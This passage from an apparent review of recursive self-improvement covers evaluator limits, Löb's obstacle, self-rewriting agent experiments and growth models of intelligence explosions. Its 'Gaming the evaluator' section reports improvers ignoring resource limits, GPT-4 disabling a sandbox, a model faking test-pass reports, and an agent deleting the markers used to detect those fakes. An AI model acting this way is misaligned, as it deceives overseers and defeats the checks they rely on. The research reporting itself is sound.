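Less demanding evaluators fail too. No procedure can pick an improvement from every list of proposals that contains one. Moser and colleagues show this with a list whose first candidate succeeds only if the procedure does not pick it. Letting the evaluator toss coins and be wrong up to a third of the time does not help, because an ordinary program could work through every sequence of tosses and adopt the more likely verdict. The theorem covers only automatic procedures, so it does not apply to an evaluator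 that consults a person, though this does not show that people judge better.

The Gödel machine avoids the problem by dropping one of the two requirements. If its axioms are true, it accepts only improvements, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many of them. A program could list all the rewrites that the axioms prove to be improvements, but no program can list all the real improvements. It would have to establish that the old program never succeeds, and a program that has not succeeded yet may still be running. If the machine missed only finitely many improvements, a programmer could add them to the first list by hand and get a complete list of real improvements, which is impossible.

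A program can improve itself even though no procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they always give the same answer. Suppose a program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time, and a rewrite uses the formula n(n + 1) ÷ 2 instead. A short proof by induction shows that the two always give the same answer. For n = 1,000, the rewrite replaces 999 additions with one addition, one multiplication and one division. Schmidhuber similarly argues that Rice's theorem concerns infinite classes of functions, whereas a real machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited life.

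Testing with a time limit also works, up to a point. An evaluator that runs a fixed number of candidates for at most T steps each can find an improvement on the timed test if the candidates include one. The contrary program q is no longer a problem, because it would have to run the whole evaluator inside itself, which takes more than T steps.

But a program can improve on the timed test while getting worse at the task. Moser and colleagues construct a series of rewrites in which this happens every time. A program might start by solving all ten tasks in a set, but too slowly for the time limit, so it scores 0. The next version solves one task fast, fails another and solves the remaining eight slowly. It scores 1, although it now solves only nine tasks. After five such rounds, the program scores 5 and solves only five tasks. The timed scores were correct throughout, and no candidate had to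 exploit the evaluator. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

### Trusting a successor

A rewrite that replaces the proof searcher creates another problem. The old program has to approve a new one whose decisions it cannot predict, since a fully predictable successor would add little. The old program could try to reason that the new one will act only on what it has proved, and that whatever it proves is true. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, prevents it from proving the second claim.

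Let T be a formal system that includes arithmetic. According to Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T already proves S. In symbols, with □S for "T proves S":

if T ⊢ (□S → S), then T ⊢ S.

This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves that if S is provable in T, then S is true. Adding the assumption that S is false gives a larger system, which proves that T does not prove S. This is equivalent to proving the larger system's own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. The larger system is therefore inconsistent, so T proves S. A system can thus prove that any proof it has of a statement would be correct only if it can already prove the statement.

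*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a forum post, illustrates the difficulty with a small model. A program faces one of two questions, "Would you like some chocolate?" or "Do you accept this other program as your successor?" It wins if it says yes to chocolate and so do all the successors it accepts, all the successors they accept, and so on. Suppose a program X says yes to chocolate and accepts a successor whenever the standard axioms of arithmetic prove that the successor wins. If those axioms are true, X wins. Yet X rejects an exact copy of itself. To accept the copy, X would need a proof from the axioms that X wins, which requires proving that the axioms never prove a losing program wins. The axioms would then prove their own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

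Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 paper on "tiling" agents, which approve successors built like themselves. A program can avoid the obstacle by reasoning with stronger axioms than its successor, so that it can prove the successor's axioms reliable. But the axioms then get weaker with each generation, whereas self-improvement is supposed to make each generation more capable.

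The obstacle appears to affect the Gödel machine too. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. But finding proofs sooner is useful only if the resulting rewrites are good, and the machine cannot prove from its axioms that, in general, whatever they imply is true.

The obstacle has several partial solutions. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff themselves constructed two endless series of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next, and their reasoning power never falls below a fixed level. The paper itself proposes letting the second agent think but not act. For a program that modifies itself, this could mean barring it from changing some of its code, which would then never improve.

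Another approach, described in *Working through a small tiling result*, is for the program to prove that proofs of safety will exist in the future, instead of proving safety directly. The program then doesn't have to infer that what is provable is true, although anyone relying on it still does. The post predicts that the method will be brittle.

A third option is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the obstacle to three assumptions about knowledge and belief, combined with sentences that refer to themselves. One assumption is that whoever knows something also knows that they know it. Many standard models of agents in game theory and computer science include all three. The paper offers two logics that avoid the obstacle.

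*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. It studies agents that maximise expected utility, and counts an agent as trusting its later self if the agent would not prefer to modify that self. In the simplest result, the agent chooses its whole plan of action at once. If rewards depend only on outward behaviour, the agent never strictly prefers a plan that includes self-modification, because some plan without it produces the same behaviour. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the proof does not require the agent to reason about a later self whose choices it cannot predict. Their first proof for an agent that makes one choice at a time assumes that the agent's separate choices already fit together well, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable".

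These results also concern an agent with no reason to change, whereas a self-improving program searches for changes worth making. A full solution would let a limited program approve a more capable one for good reasons, and none of these proposals does that in general.

The obstacle is most serious for programs that require proof. An engineer who tests a successor on a thousand varied problems has evidence that it is reliable, and Löb's theorem does not weaken that evidence. The remaining risk, as with any testing, is that the successor will fail in situations the tests left out.

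### Does lasting self-improvement require self-simulation?

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a system can keep improving itself without outside help only if it can simulate itself. They call the point at which a system gains this ability the introspection threshold.

The construction combines a simulator that runs a program for at most T steps and records what happens, an evaluator that judges the record, and a modifier that edits the program's code based on that judgment. Kleene's theorem guarantees that there is a program that applies all three to itself and outputs a successor, which can do the same again. The limit of T steps ensures that every simulation ends and avoids Rice's theorem, as timed testing does. If the evaluator checks proofs and the modifier searches for them, the program is equivalent to a Gödel machine.

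The formula in the paper needs a small correction. Applying Kleene's theorem directly to the three linked procedures gives a program whose behavior the modification doesn't change. The intended program comes from applying the theorem to "print the modified version of x", as with the quine.

Zhang and colleagues support their conjecture with two theorems. The first is that a program of this kind can turn itself into any other program through a series of working versions. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that goes through all possible texts, shortest first. Such a process would eventually reach an excellent program, along with every useless one, but could not tell them apart. A practical corollary is that a program that can rewrite all its code can also rewrite any safety rule in it, so only something outside the program can guarantee that the rule is enforced.

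The second theorem concerns a self-contained program that can make any chosen edit to its own code. One such edit is the empty edit, which reproduces the entire code unchanged. The program cannot contain a literal copy of its own code, so it must contain a description of the code and the machinery to expand it, as a quine does. This shows that such a program needs a description of itself, but not that it must simulate itself. Living things carry a description of themselves in their genes, and they have evolved to become far more complex without any organism simulating itself.

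Zhang and colleagues also review how well language models can model themselves, predict their own behaviour, and notice and correct their own errors. The evidence is mixed. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models are better at judging which questions they can answer. In 2025, Binder and colleagues found that a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict the first one's behaviour, which suggests that models have some access to their own workings. The same year, Song and colleagues tested 21 models and found no such advantage when the models judged grammar.

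Results on error correction are less encouraging. Madaan and colleagues found in 2023 that models that repeatedly revised their own answers stopped improving after a few rounds. Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that models often made their reasoning worse when they revised it without outside feedback. Zhang and colleagues call the overall picture "quasi-introspection". They say that a model's weights are far too large to fit into the text it can read at once. They also say that a single pass through the network is too short for an open-ended simulation, although a model can partly get around this by writing out its reasoning. However, several of these studies are at least two years old, and tests of unaided revision are a poor guide to what an agent can do when it runs its code and sees the errors.

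A laboratory can find better training methods by experiment, possibly without people, even if its models do not understand themselves. An AI agent could train two small models by different methods, test both, and use the better method to train its successor. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition of a self-contained system, this improvement would not be autonomous, because the agent depends on code and tests from outside. But that definition is very strict. It also excludes a program that reads its own file from a disk, because the operating system supplies the code, even though no person has to take part.

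The introspection threshold therefore differs from the independence threshold, because an automated laboratory could keep running such comparisons without people and without simulating itself. It also differs from the gain threshold. The program in the first theorem accepts every change and works through all possible texts in order. It fully meets the condition for introspection, but its later versions need not be better than its first.

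## What self-rewriting programs have done in experiments

The self-rewriting programs that people have built rely on tests rather than proof, and they all run roughly the same loop. The system proposes a change to some code, runs the changed code on a set of tasks, scores it, and keeps or discards the change. Then it starts again from whatever it kept. In recent systems, a language model proposes the changes, usually to its own scaffold, so its weights stay the same.

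Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, use "improver" to mean the machinery that proposes, tests and selects changes. They point out that a loop can produce better and better agents while its improver stays the same, which is what Yudkowsky calls non-recursive optimisation. Improvements compound only if the improver gets better too.

### EURISKO

The best-known early example is EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford around 1980. It stored its heuristics, or rules of thumb, in the same form as the concepts it studied, so one heuristic could modify another. In 1981 Lenat won a national tournament of the space-war game Traveller with a fleet he had used EURISKO to design. He won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. But Lenat had reviewed the program's results between runs and steered it, and credited himself with about 60 per cent of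 the first victory.

EURISKO rated each heuristic with a number called worth, which rose when the heuristic led to something useful. One heuristic soon reached almost the highest possible worth. Lenat found that whenever the program made a valuable discovery, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers.

In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown explained why such programs stall. AM, EURISKO's predecessor, had invented mathematical concepts by making small changes to short Lisp programs. Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small change to a short program often produced another meaningful concept. As the programs grew longer, most changes produced nonsense. Lenat had to design a new language for EURISKO's heuristics before small changes to them became productive again, and EURISKO eventually ran out of useful changes too. He decided the program lacked everyday knowledge, and began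 a project called Cyc to write it down by hand.

### The same loop with stronger and weaker models

Language models ease Lenat's difficulty, because a model can take the code and the goal into account, and far more of its changes make sense. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, used one to improve an improver. Their starting program, the seed improver, takes any program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. They then gave the seed improver its own code to improve. In symbols,

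I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L),

where I_t is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model, and û scores an improver by the average quality of the programs it produces on a practice task.

The practice task was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. Each string has a label that records whether a hidden subset of its bits contains an odd number of ones, but some labels are wrong. A program has to predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4, the average score on fresh puzzles started at about 61 per cent and rose over the first few rounds, while with GPT-3.5 it started at 65 per cent and fell. Only 3 of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained 3 per cent or more. Scores with a third model, Mixtral, also fell, but more slowly, because most of its changes were harmless, such as better documentation.

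GPT-3.5 often generated sensible ideas but implemented them badly. For example, it proposed an improver that replaces random text in a program, with a small probability for each line. If that probability is 1 per cent, a ten-line solution to the puzzle stays unchanged about 90 per cent of the time, but a sixty-line improver only about 55 per cent. A method that did little harm on the practice task could therefore break the improver when applied to it.

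This is the closest result to a laboratory demonstration of von Neumann's critical size, below which machines build only worse machines. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) reports a similar result from the same year, in which Xue and Yang let a model design its own improvement process as it ran. The method beat more conventional ones with a strong model but lost to them with a medium one. A handful of models is too few to show how sharp the transition is, and the models differ in many ways besides strength.

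STOP with GPT-4 passed the self-rewriting threshold, since its improver could rewrite itself without getting worse on average. The improver also got better at improving programs. Zelikman and colleagues took a version evolved on the bit puzzle and had it improve programs for five other tasks. On 3-SAT, a logic problem, its programs scored 75 per cent, against 21 per cent for the seed improver's. On an assignment problem similar to scheduling, the scores were 22.1 and 20.6 per cent. But these results don't show each improvement leading to a larger one. GPT-4 mostly rediscovered known search methods, such as keeping the best few attempts and building on each, and the supply of such methods is limited.

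### An archive of coding agents

STOP kept only one improver at a time, so a bad change could harm every later version. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead kept an archive of every working version. It began with a simple coding agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. The agent could rewrite all its own Python code, including its prompts, tools and working methods. The language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), the tests and the rules for running the archive stayed fixed.

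In each round, the system chose a parent from the archive. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, examined the log of a task the parent had failed and suggested one general improvement. The parent then added that improvement to its own code, producing a child. The child attempted ten tasks, then more if it did well, and entered the archive if it could still edit code.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to

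1 ÷ (1 + e^{−10(a − 0.5)}) × 1 ÷ (1 + n),

where a is the share of tasks it solved and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. After nine working children its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves only 20 per cent. The search therefore favours good agents but keeps returning to neglected ones.

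After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, compared with 20 per cent for the original agent. Among other changes, the system had replaced its crude file editor with one that could alter a single passage, and had added a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 exercises used in the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full set. About a third of the gain on the 50 exercises therefore did not carry over to the full set.

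Zhang, Hu and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which mattered:

| Version | SWE-bench score |
|---|---|
| Original agent | 20.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% |
| No archive, latest agent only | 23.0% |

When the original agent made every change, the score still rose by 19 points, so about two-thirds of the full gain did not require agents to get better at rewriting agents. The other 11 points are evidence that later agents did get better at it. In the full system, 51 per cent of rewritten agents could still edit code, compared with 33 per cent when the original agent did all the rewriting, which also suggests improvement. The evidence is limited because the repeat runs described in the paper were only on Polyglot. The full system also cost about $22,000 to run on SWE-bench, compared with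 about $10,000 for the version in which the original agent made every change.

The improvements partly carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the older Claude, the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent of SWE-bench tasks, while the original solved 19 per cent. But the agent evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini scored only about one percentage point higher than the original on either Claude model. Some scaffold changes are generally useful, while others compensate for one model's weaknesses.

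### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine treats a high coding score as a sign that an agent will be good at improving itself. This is plausible because rewriting an agent is a coding task, but Wang and colleagues found only a weak link when they compared each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. In runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot. They found similar figures for SICA, a system that promotes its best agent to edit the system's entire code (*Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, 2026). An agent's own score therefore accounted for only about 8 to 20 per cent of the variation in its descendants' best scores.

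The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by family record instead. It pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade:

estimated promise = tests passed by the clade ÷ tests attempted by the clade.

Suppose one agent passes 10 of 20 tests and its children pass 16 of 40, while another passes 8 of 20 and its children pass 22 of 40. The first agent scores higher on its own, but the system is more likely to expand the second, because it and its children together pass 50 per cent of their tests, compared with 43 per cent for the first agent and its children. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, these combined pass rates had a correlation of 0.78 with later success on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, after they removed the results that would have made the comparison circular.

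The better estimate mainly saved computing time, with a smaller gain in ability. Starting from an agent that solved 40 per cent of a 60-task sample, the Huxley machine reached 56.7 per cent and the Darwin machine 53.3 per cent, a difference of two tasks. The Huxley machine used less than half the processor time. In a longer run on all 500 tasks in the checked version of SWE-bench, it improved a stronger starting agent from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. On 207 tasks from outside that set, the starting agent solved 34.8 per cent and the improved agent 40.1 per cent. SWE-agent, a leading agent designed by people, solved 39.6 per cent with the same language model, one task fewer than the improved agent.

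### Gaming the evaluator

A loop that keeps whatever scores well will also keep changes that exploit mistakes in the scoring. Zelikman and colleagues saw programs reach an "accuracy" of over 1,000 per cent on the bit puzzle because they returned their predictions in an array of the wrong shape. This can happen, for example, if the scoring code compares every prediction with every answer. With 100 test strings, it would make 10,000 comparisons. If half match by chance and the code divides the 5,000 matches by 100, the reported accuracy is 5,000 per cent.

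The loop also selected improvers that ignored limits on resources. When nothing enforced the limits on how often an improver could call the language model, most early versions respected them, but versions that ignored them scored better. Zelikman and colleagues also asked for 10,000 rewrites of an improver that ran code inside a sandbox, an environment restricted to prevent damage. GPT-4 disabled the sandbox in 0.42 per cent of them, usually with a comment about efficiency, and GPT-3.5 did so in 0.12 per cent. An explicit warning did not reduce the rate.

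The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a more elaborate case. Zhang, Hu and colleagues noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when its input grew very long, sometimes wrote out a test command and a report that every test had passed, although it had run nothing. They started a separate run in which agents scored points for preventing this. The scaffold inserted markers whenever the model really used a tool, and the detector flagged an imitation if the markers appeared in the model's own text. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by legitimate means. Another got a perfect score after two changes by deleting the code that inserted the markers, so the detector could no longer catch invented test results. The agents had been told not to change the markers and could not see the detector's code.

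Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, let the evaluator improve along with the agents. Their system divides the search into periods, and a single AI reviewer grades every agent's work within each period. Meanwhile, rival reviewers compete on a fixed set of examples with trusted verdicts, such as patches that a project accepted or rejected. A rival takes over at the end of the period only if it does better than the current reviewer on those examples. If one does, the system deletes all the scores that depended on the old reviewer, since they are not comparable with new ones.

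On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the best agent from this search solved 82.1 per cent of previously unseen tasks. The best agent from a Huxley-style search with a fixed evaluator solved 75.0 per cent. Both ran on GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, where the model solved 68.8 per cent in a simple scaffold. Switching to high effort in the simple scaffold raised the score to 83.0 per cent, so the evolved scaffold added about as much at low effort as the extra reasoning did. At high effort, the evolved scaffold scored 85.7 per cent, 2.7 points more than the simple one.

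The method matters more for work that has no automatic test. Reviewers in the fixed-evaluator search accepted machine-written scientific papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues corrected this by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting machine-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates, which is right only if the two kinds are equally good. With such reviewers guiding it, the system's paper writer raised its average acceptance rate from 21.8 to 40.5 per cent, as judged by a panel of four AI reviewers. But one of the four came from the same search, and the strictest of the others accepted only 5 per cent of the papers, up from 1 per cent. The process still depends on examples judged by people, and a reviewer that has learned to match those examples may be wrong about work unlike any of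 them.

### Changing the model itself

AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses language models to improve programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer supplies instructions, starting code and an evaluator. The models then propose changes, and the system keeps the programs that work and score best. AlphaEvolve does not normally rewrite its own search code. But its language models belong to Google's Gemini family, and one of the programs it improved was a matrix multiplication routine used to train Gemini. Google DeepMind reported that this made the routine 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

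This is a small instance of recursive self-improvement in the broad sense. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1 per cent. A shorter training run also does not make the next model better at finding savings unless Google uses the time saved for more training or more experiments.

People still had to set up and correct the automated search. Google's 2026 paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity. In the typical sequence it reports, people design an environment, try a small run, work out why results on fresh data lag behind the scores the system optimised, run a larger search, and fix the new computing bottlenecks.

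AlphaEvolve leaves the weights of its models unchanged during a search. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts it with TTT-Discover, which adjusts a model's weights to suit the problem. Other methods train a model on its own work. Liu and colleagues describe STaR, which filters a model's written solutions and trains the model on those that remain, and R-Zero, in which one model sets problems and another learns to solve them. People still design the training procedure in these methods. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggested that a future Darwin machine could rewrite its own training script as well as its scaffold, but left this out because training a large model takes so much computing.

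In a similar, small-scale experiment with the Red Queen machine, agents wrote the reward functions that trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk. Iacob and colleagues then tested the same functions on jumping. When the search gradually added obstacles to the walking task, all five runs produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of five when the task stayed the same. However, the agents were improving the training of the robot's controller, not the training of their own language model.

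Training on a model's own output can cause model collapse, in which each generation loses some of the variety of the last. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's training texts are about a rare subject, and the next model trains only on 100 texts that the first one writes. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of the 100 mentions the subject. In that case, neither the second model nor any later one will have examples of it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite Shumailov and colleagues, who demonstrated this kind of decline, and Dohmatob and colleagues, who found that even a tiny share of synthetic data could stop larger training sets from helping.

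Collapse is not inevitable, though. In 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing the old data in each generation with adding the new data to it. In a simple statistical model, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so after ten generations it is ten times as large as after the first. With accumulation, the error after n generations is at most

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

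times the first generation's, and this sum never exceeds about 1.64. The two findings are compatible, because an error can stay within a limit and still stop falling as the data grows.

Keeping the original data prevents decay but doesn't make a model better. For that, the model's output has to pass a check that adds information, such as running a program or comparing an answer with a known one. Liu and colleagues mention Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents reasoning tasks and a computer verifies them by running code. This works well where checking is quick and reliable, as in programming and mathematics. In other fields, the model may learn to satisfy a bad evaluator instead.

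### Why the loops level off

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conclude from their review that most self-improvement loops soon level off. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues offer a general explanation based on whether the set of programs a system can reach stays fixed or expands.

They begin with a quality score V between 0 and 1. If the first draft has quality V₀ and round t adds an improvement ηₜ, then

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V₀.

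If the maximum score is 1, a system that starts at 0.2 can improve by 0.1 at most eight times. If it keeps improving forever, its improvements must shrink towards zero. The same is true of any fixed ceiling, so a system can gain at least a fixed amount in every round forever only if it has no such ceiling.

An agent may be able to expand the set of programs it can reach even when its model is frozen. For example, it might write a script that tests each part of a large program separately, then use it to find and check repairs that were previously out of reach. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools in this way while working on a task. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that new scaffolds can expand the reachable set for a while, but that every model has a ceiling that no scaffold it writes can raise. On these assumptions,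 a scaffold may produce bursts of progress before the loop levels off, and going further requires a better model.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. On a test with a maximum score, gains in percentage points shrink even if the failure rate keeps halving. Shrinking gains also do not always imply a ceiling. If the gains are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total eventually passes any number, although it takes 12,367 rounds to pass 10.

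The ultimate ceiling may also be very high, because a scaffold is ordinary code. In principle, a frozen model could write a scaffold that trains a second, better model and uses it. Under the theorem, everything the second model did would count as part of what the first could reach. A fixed model limits a loop most clearly when the loop cannot train another model, as in STOP and the Darwin machine.

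The experimental evidence fits the explanation without confirming it. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had agents revise their own solutions to 55 bug reports over four rounds, and the gains shrank towards zero. They also found that in 401 real programming sessions involving AI, each successive set of changes tended to be smaller. But 9,395 sessions from before AI tools showed the same pattern, so it may reflect how software projects proceed. The paper proposes a more decisive experiment that would keep the model fixed, add abilities to the scaffold one at a time, and measure both the gain per round and the number of tasks the agent can solve at all when given many tries.

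Adding more agents helped less than one might expect. Thirty runs using two Claude models and a few variations of the instructions mostly failed on the same problems. A majority of the runs failed on 42 per cent of the tasks, so a vote among the agents would have failed on those tasks too. Agents built on more varied models might do better.

### Better at the task or better at improving?

A rising benchmark score doesn't prove that a system has become better at improving itself, and neither does the ability to edit its own improvement procedure. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Gödel Agent and HyperAgents, that can edit even the procedure they use to modify themselves, but those edits could make the procedure better, worse or just different.

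A direct test would give an early and a late version of the same system the same programs to improve, with the same language model, budget and evaluator. If the late version's results are better, the system has become a better improver. STOP comes closest to passing this test, because its evolved improver beat the seed improver on five unfamiliar tasks. The Darwin machine's comparison with a fixed improver also suggests that the system became a better improver, but the two improvers worked on different agents after the first few rounds, so their starting points were no longer equal.

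The Huxley machine's clade score is useful for choosing parents but does not isolate an agent's skill at making improvements. Children inherit their parent's code, so an agent with excellent tools may have high-scoring descendants even if it makes poor changes. The clearest evidence from the Red Queen machine concerns its evolved grader, which judged mathematical proofs more accurately than graders from a fixed-evaluator search and took a third of the search resources. A more accurate grader should help the system select better changes, but it does not show that the system proposes better ones. AlphaEvolve reduced the resources needed for training, but that does not in itself make the next search more inventive.

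To measure the gain of the loop, researchers would have to repeat the direct test for every generation, on a scale without a maximum. For example, they could have each generation speed up other programs and score it by the percentage increase in their speed. Scores of 10, 12 and 14.4 per cent from successive generations, on equally difficult programs, would mean the improver was getting better at an accelerating rate, while 10, 11 and 11.5 per cent would mean it was getting better but levelling off.

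## When each improvement produces a larger one

Liu and colleagues point out that a program may get better at improving itself for several generations and still not keep accelerating. A diagram of the feedback loop does not show whether it will, because according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) such a structure "supplies no growth law by itself". A growth law gives the speed of improvement at each level of ability, and anyone who adopts one can work out where the gain threshold lies.

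### The growth equation

The simplest growth law makes the rate of improvement depend on a power of capability:

rate of improvement = k × A^p,

where A is the system's capability, k sets the overall speed, and p is the growth exponent. If p is 1, a system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast. If p is 2, it improves four times as fast, and if p is 0, no faster than before.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage rate of growth, k × A^{p−1}, which rises as the system improves if p is above 1 and falls if p is below 1. Suppose one round of improvement doubles a system's capability, an increase of 100 per cent. The next round adds about 123 per cent if p = 1.3, because 2^{0.3} is about 1.23, but only 87 per cent if p = 0.8. The loop's gain is therefore above 1 exactly when p is above 1.

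To find how capability changes over time, move everything that involves A to one side of the equation and integrate. If capability starts at A₀ and p is not 1, then after a time t

A^{1−p} = A₀^{1−p} + (1 − p)kt.

When p is between 0 and 1, capability grows as a power of time. It has no ceiling, but each doubling takes longer than the last. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) gives the example of p = ½, where capability grows roughly with the square of time. When p is exactly 1, capability grows exponentially, as A₀e^{kt}, and every doubling takes the same amount of time.

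When p is above 1, the same formula becomes

1 ÷ A^{p−1} = 1 ÷ A₀^{p−1} − (p − 1)kt.

The right-hand side now shrinks at a steady rate and reaches zero at

t* = 1 ÷ ((p − 1)kA₀^{p−1}).

As t approaches t*, A passes every finite value. This is called a finite-time blow-up: doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a limited time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. On the usual reading, the equation may fit well over a large range of capabilities, but something it leaves out becomes dominant before t*.

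The sharp divide between exponential growth and blow-up comes partly from assuming a power law. Ord gives an intermediate case. Let A be the number of AI researchers, and suppose that each one's contribution is proportional to log A, because they learn a little from one another. The rate of improvement is then k × A × log A. Starting from two researchers with k = 1, there would be about 1.1 million after three years. This growth eventually overtakes any exponential, yet A stays finite at every date. Growth can therefore keep accelerating without leading to a blow-up, and delays in the loop make a blow-up even harder to reach.

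### AI in the research equation

The growth equation does not explain why p should have any particular value. For that, economists who study AI usually turn to a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995:

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^{1−β}.

Here L is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, and δ is a constant for the researchers' productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, represents crowding. With λ = 0.8, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.74 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β, which is above 0, represents ideas getting harder to find. With β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts its percentage growth rate by about 29 per cent if L stays the same.

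A fixed group of researchers can't produce even exponential growth in this model, because the exponent on A, 1 − β, is less than 1. Jones attributed the steady growth of real economies to better technology supporting a growing population, which supplied more researchers.

AI could supply them much faster. Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, and let AI do all the research on a fixed amount of computing power, C. Doubling the efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much AI research, so L = C × A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

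rate of improvement = δC^λ × A^{1+λ−β}.

This is the growth equation again, with k = δC^λ and

p = 1 + λ − β.

The threshold is λ = β. When λ is greater than β, the extra AI labour speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down.

A small change in these exponents has a large effect. The table compares exponential growth with two Jones cases, both with λ = 0.8. In all three columns, k = 1 and capability starts at 1.

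| Years | β = 1, so p = 0.8 | Exponential, p = 1 | β = 0.5, so p = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 21 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20 | 2,154 |
| 10 | 243 | 22,026 | blow-up after 3.3 years |

With p = 1.3, the first doubling takes about 0.63 years and each later one takes 81 per cent as long as the last, so the entire infinite series of doublings takes 3.3 years. With p = 0.8, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last. Growing to 243 times the starting level in ten years would still be remarkable, but it is far below the exponential case. After one year, the three columns are so close that measurement error could hide the difference.

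Researchers often state the threshold in terms of a different number, the returns to research, r. This is the number of doublings of efficiency that follow from one doubling of total research effort. In Jones's model, doubling the number of researchers throughout eventually multiplies A^β by 2^λ, and so multiplies A by 2^{λ/β}. Therefore

r = λ ÷ β.

With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, r is 1.6. One doubling of research effort makes AI about three times as efficient, which triples AI labour, more than enough to double effort again. If β is 1 instead, r is 0.8, and one doubling of effort raises efficiency by a factor of only 1.74, which is too little for the next doubling.

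Since p = 1 + β(r − 1), p and r cross 1 together, but they are different quantities, and Ord's use of the letter r for the growth exponent makes them easy to confuse. The returns to research, r, show which side of the threshold a loop is on. The growth exponent, p, also determines how sharply growth speeds up or slows down. If λ were 0.4 and β were 0.25, r would still be 1.6, but p would be 1.15 instead of 1.3. With k = 1 and the same start, the blow-up would come after 6.7 years instead of 3.3.

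The advantage of r is that researchers can estimate it from past data without knowing λ and β separately. Cunningham and colleagues show that in a period of steady growth, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

### What the Jones model leaves out

Because A measures efficiency, Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion". The equation describes a growing number of AI researchers of the same quality, whereas an actual intelligence explosion would require better ones. Ord treats the model as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on increasing their own intelligence whenever that was the better use of their time. This is reasonable if the AI can already do every part of the research, but if it can't, adding copies may not help.

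Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds a model around that problem. The Jones equation implies that enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. Progress then requires both greater efficiency, so that fixed computing power supplies more AI labour, and greater capability, so that fewer tasks remain for people.

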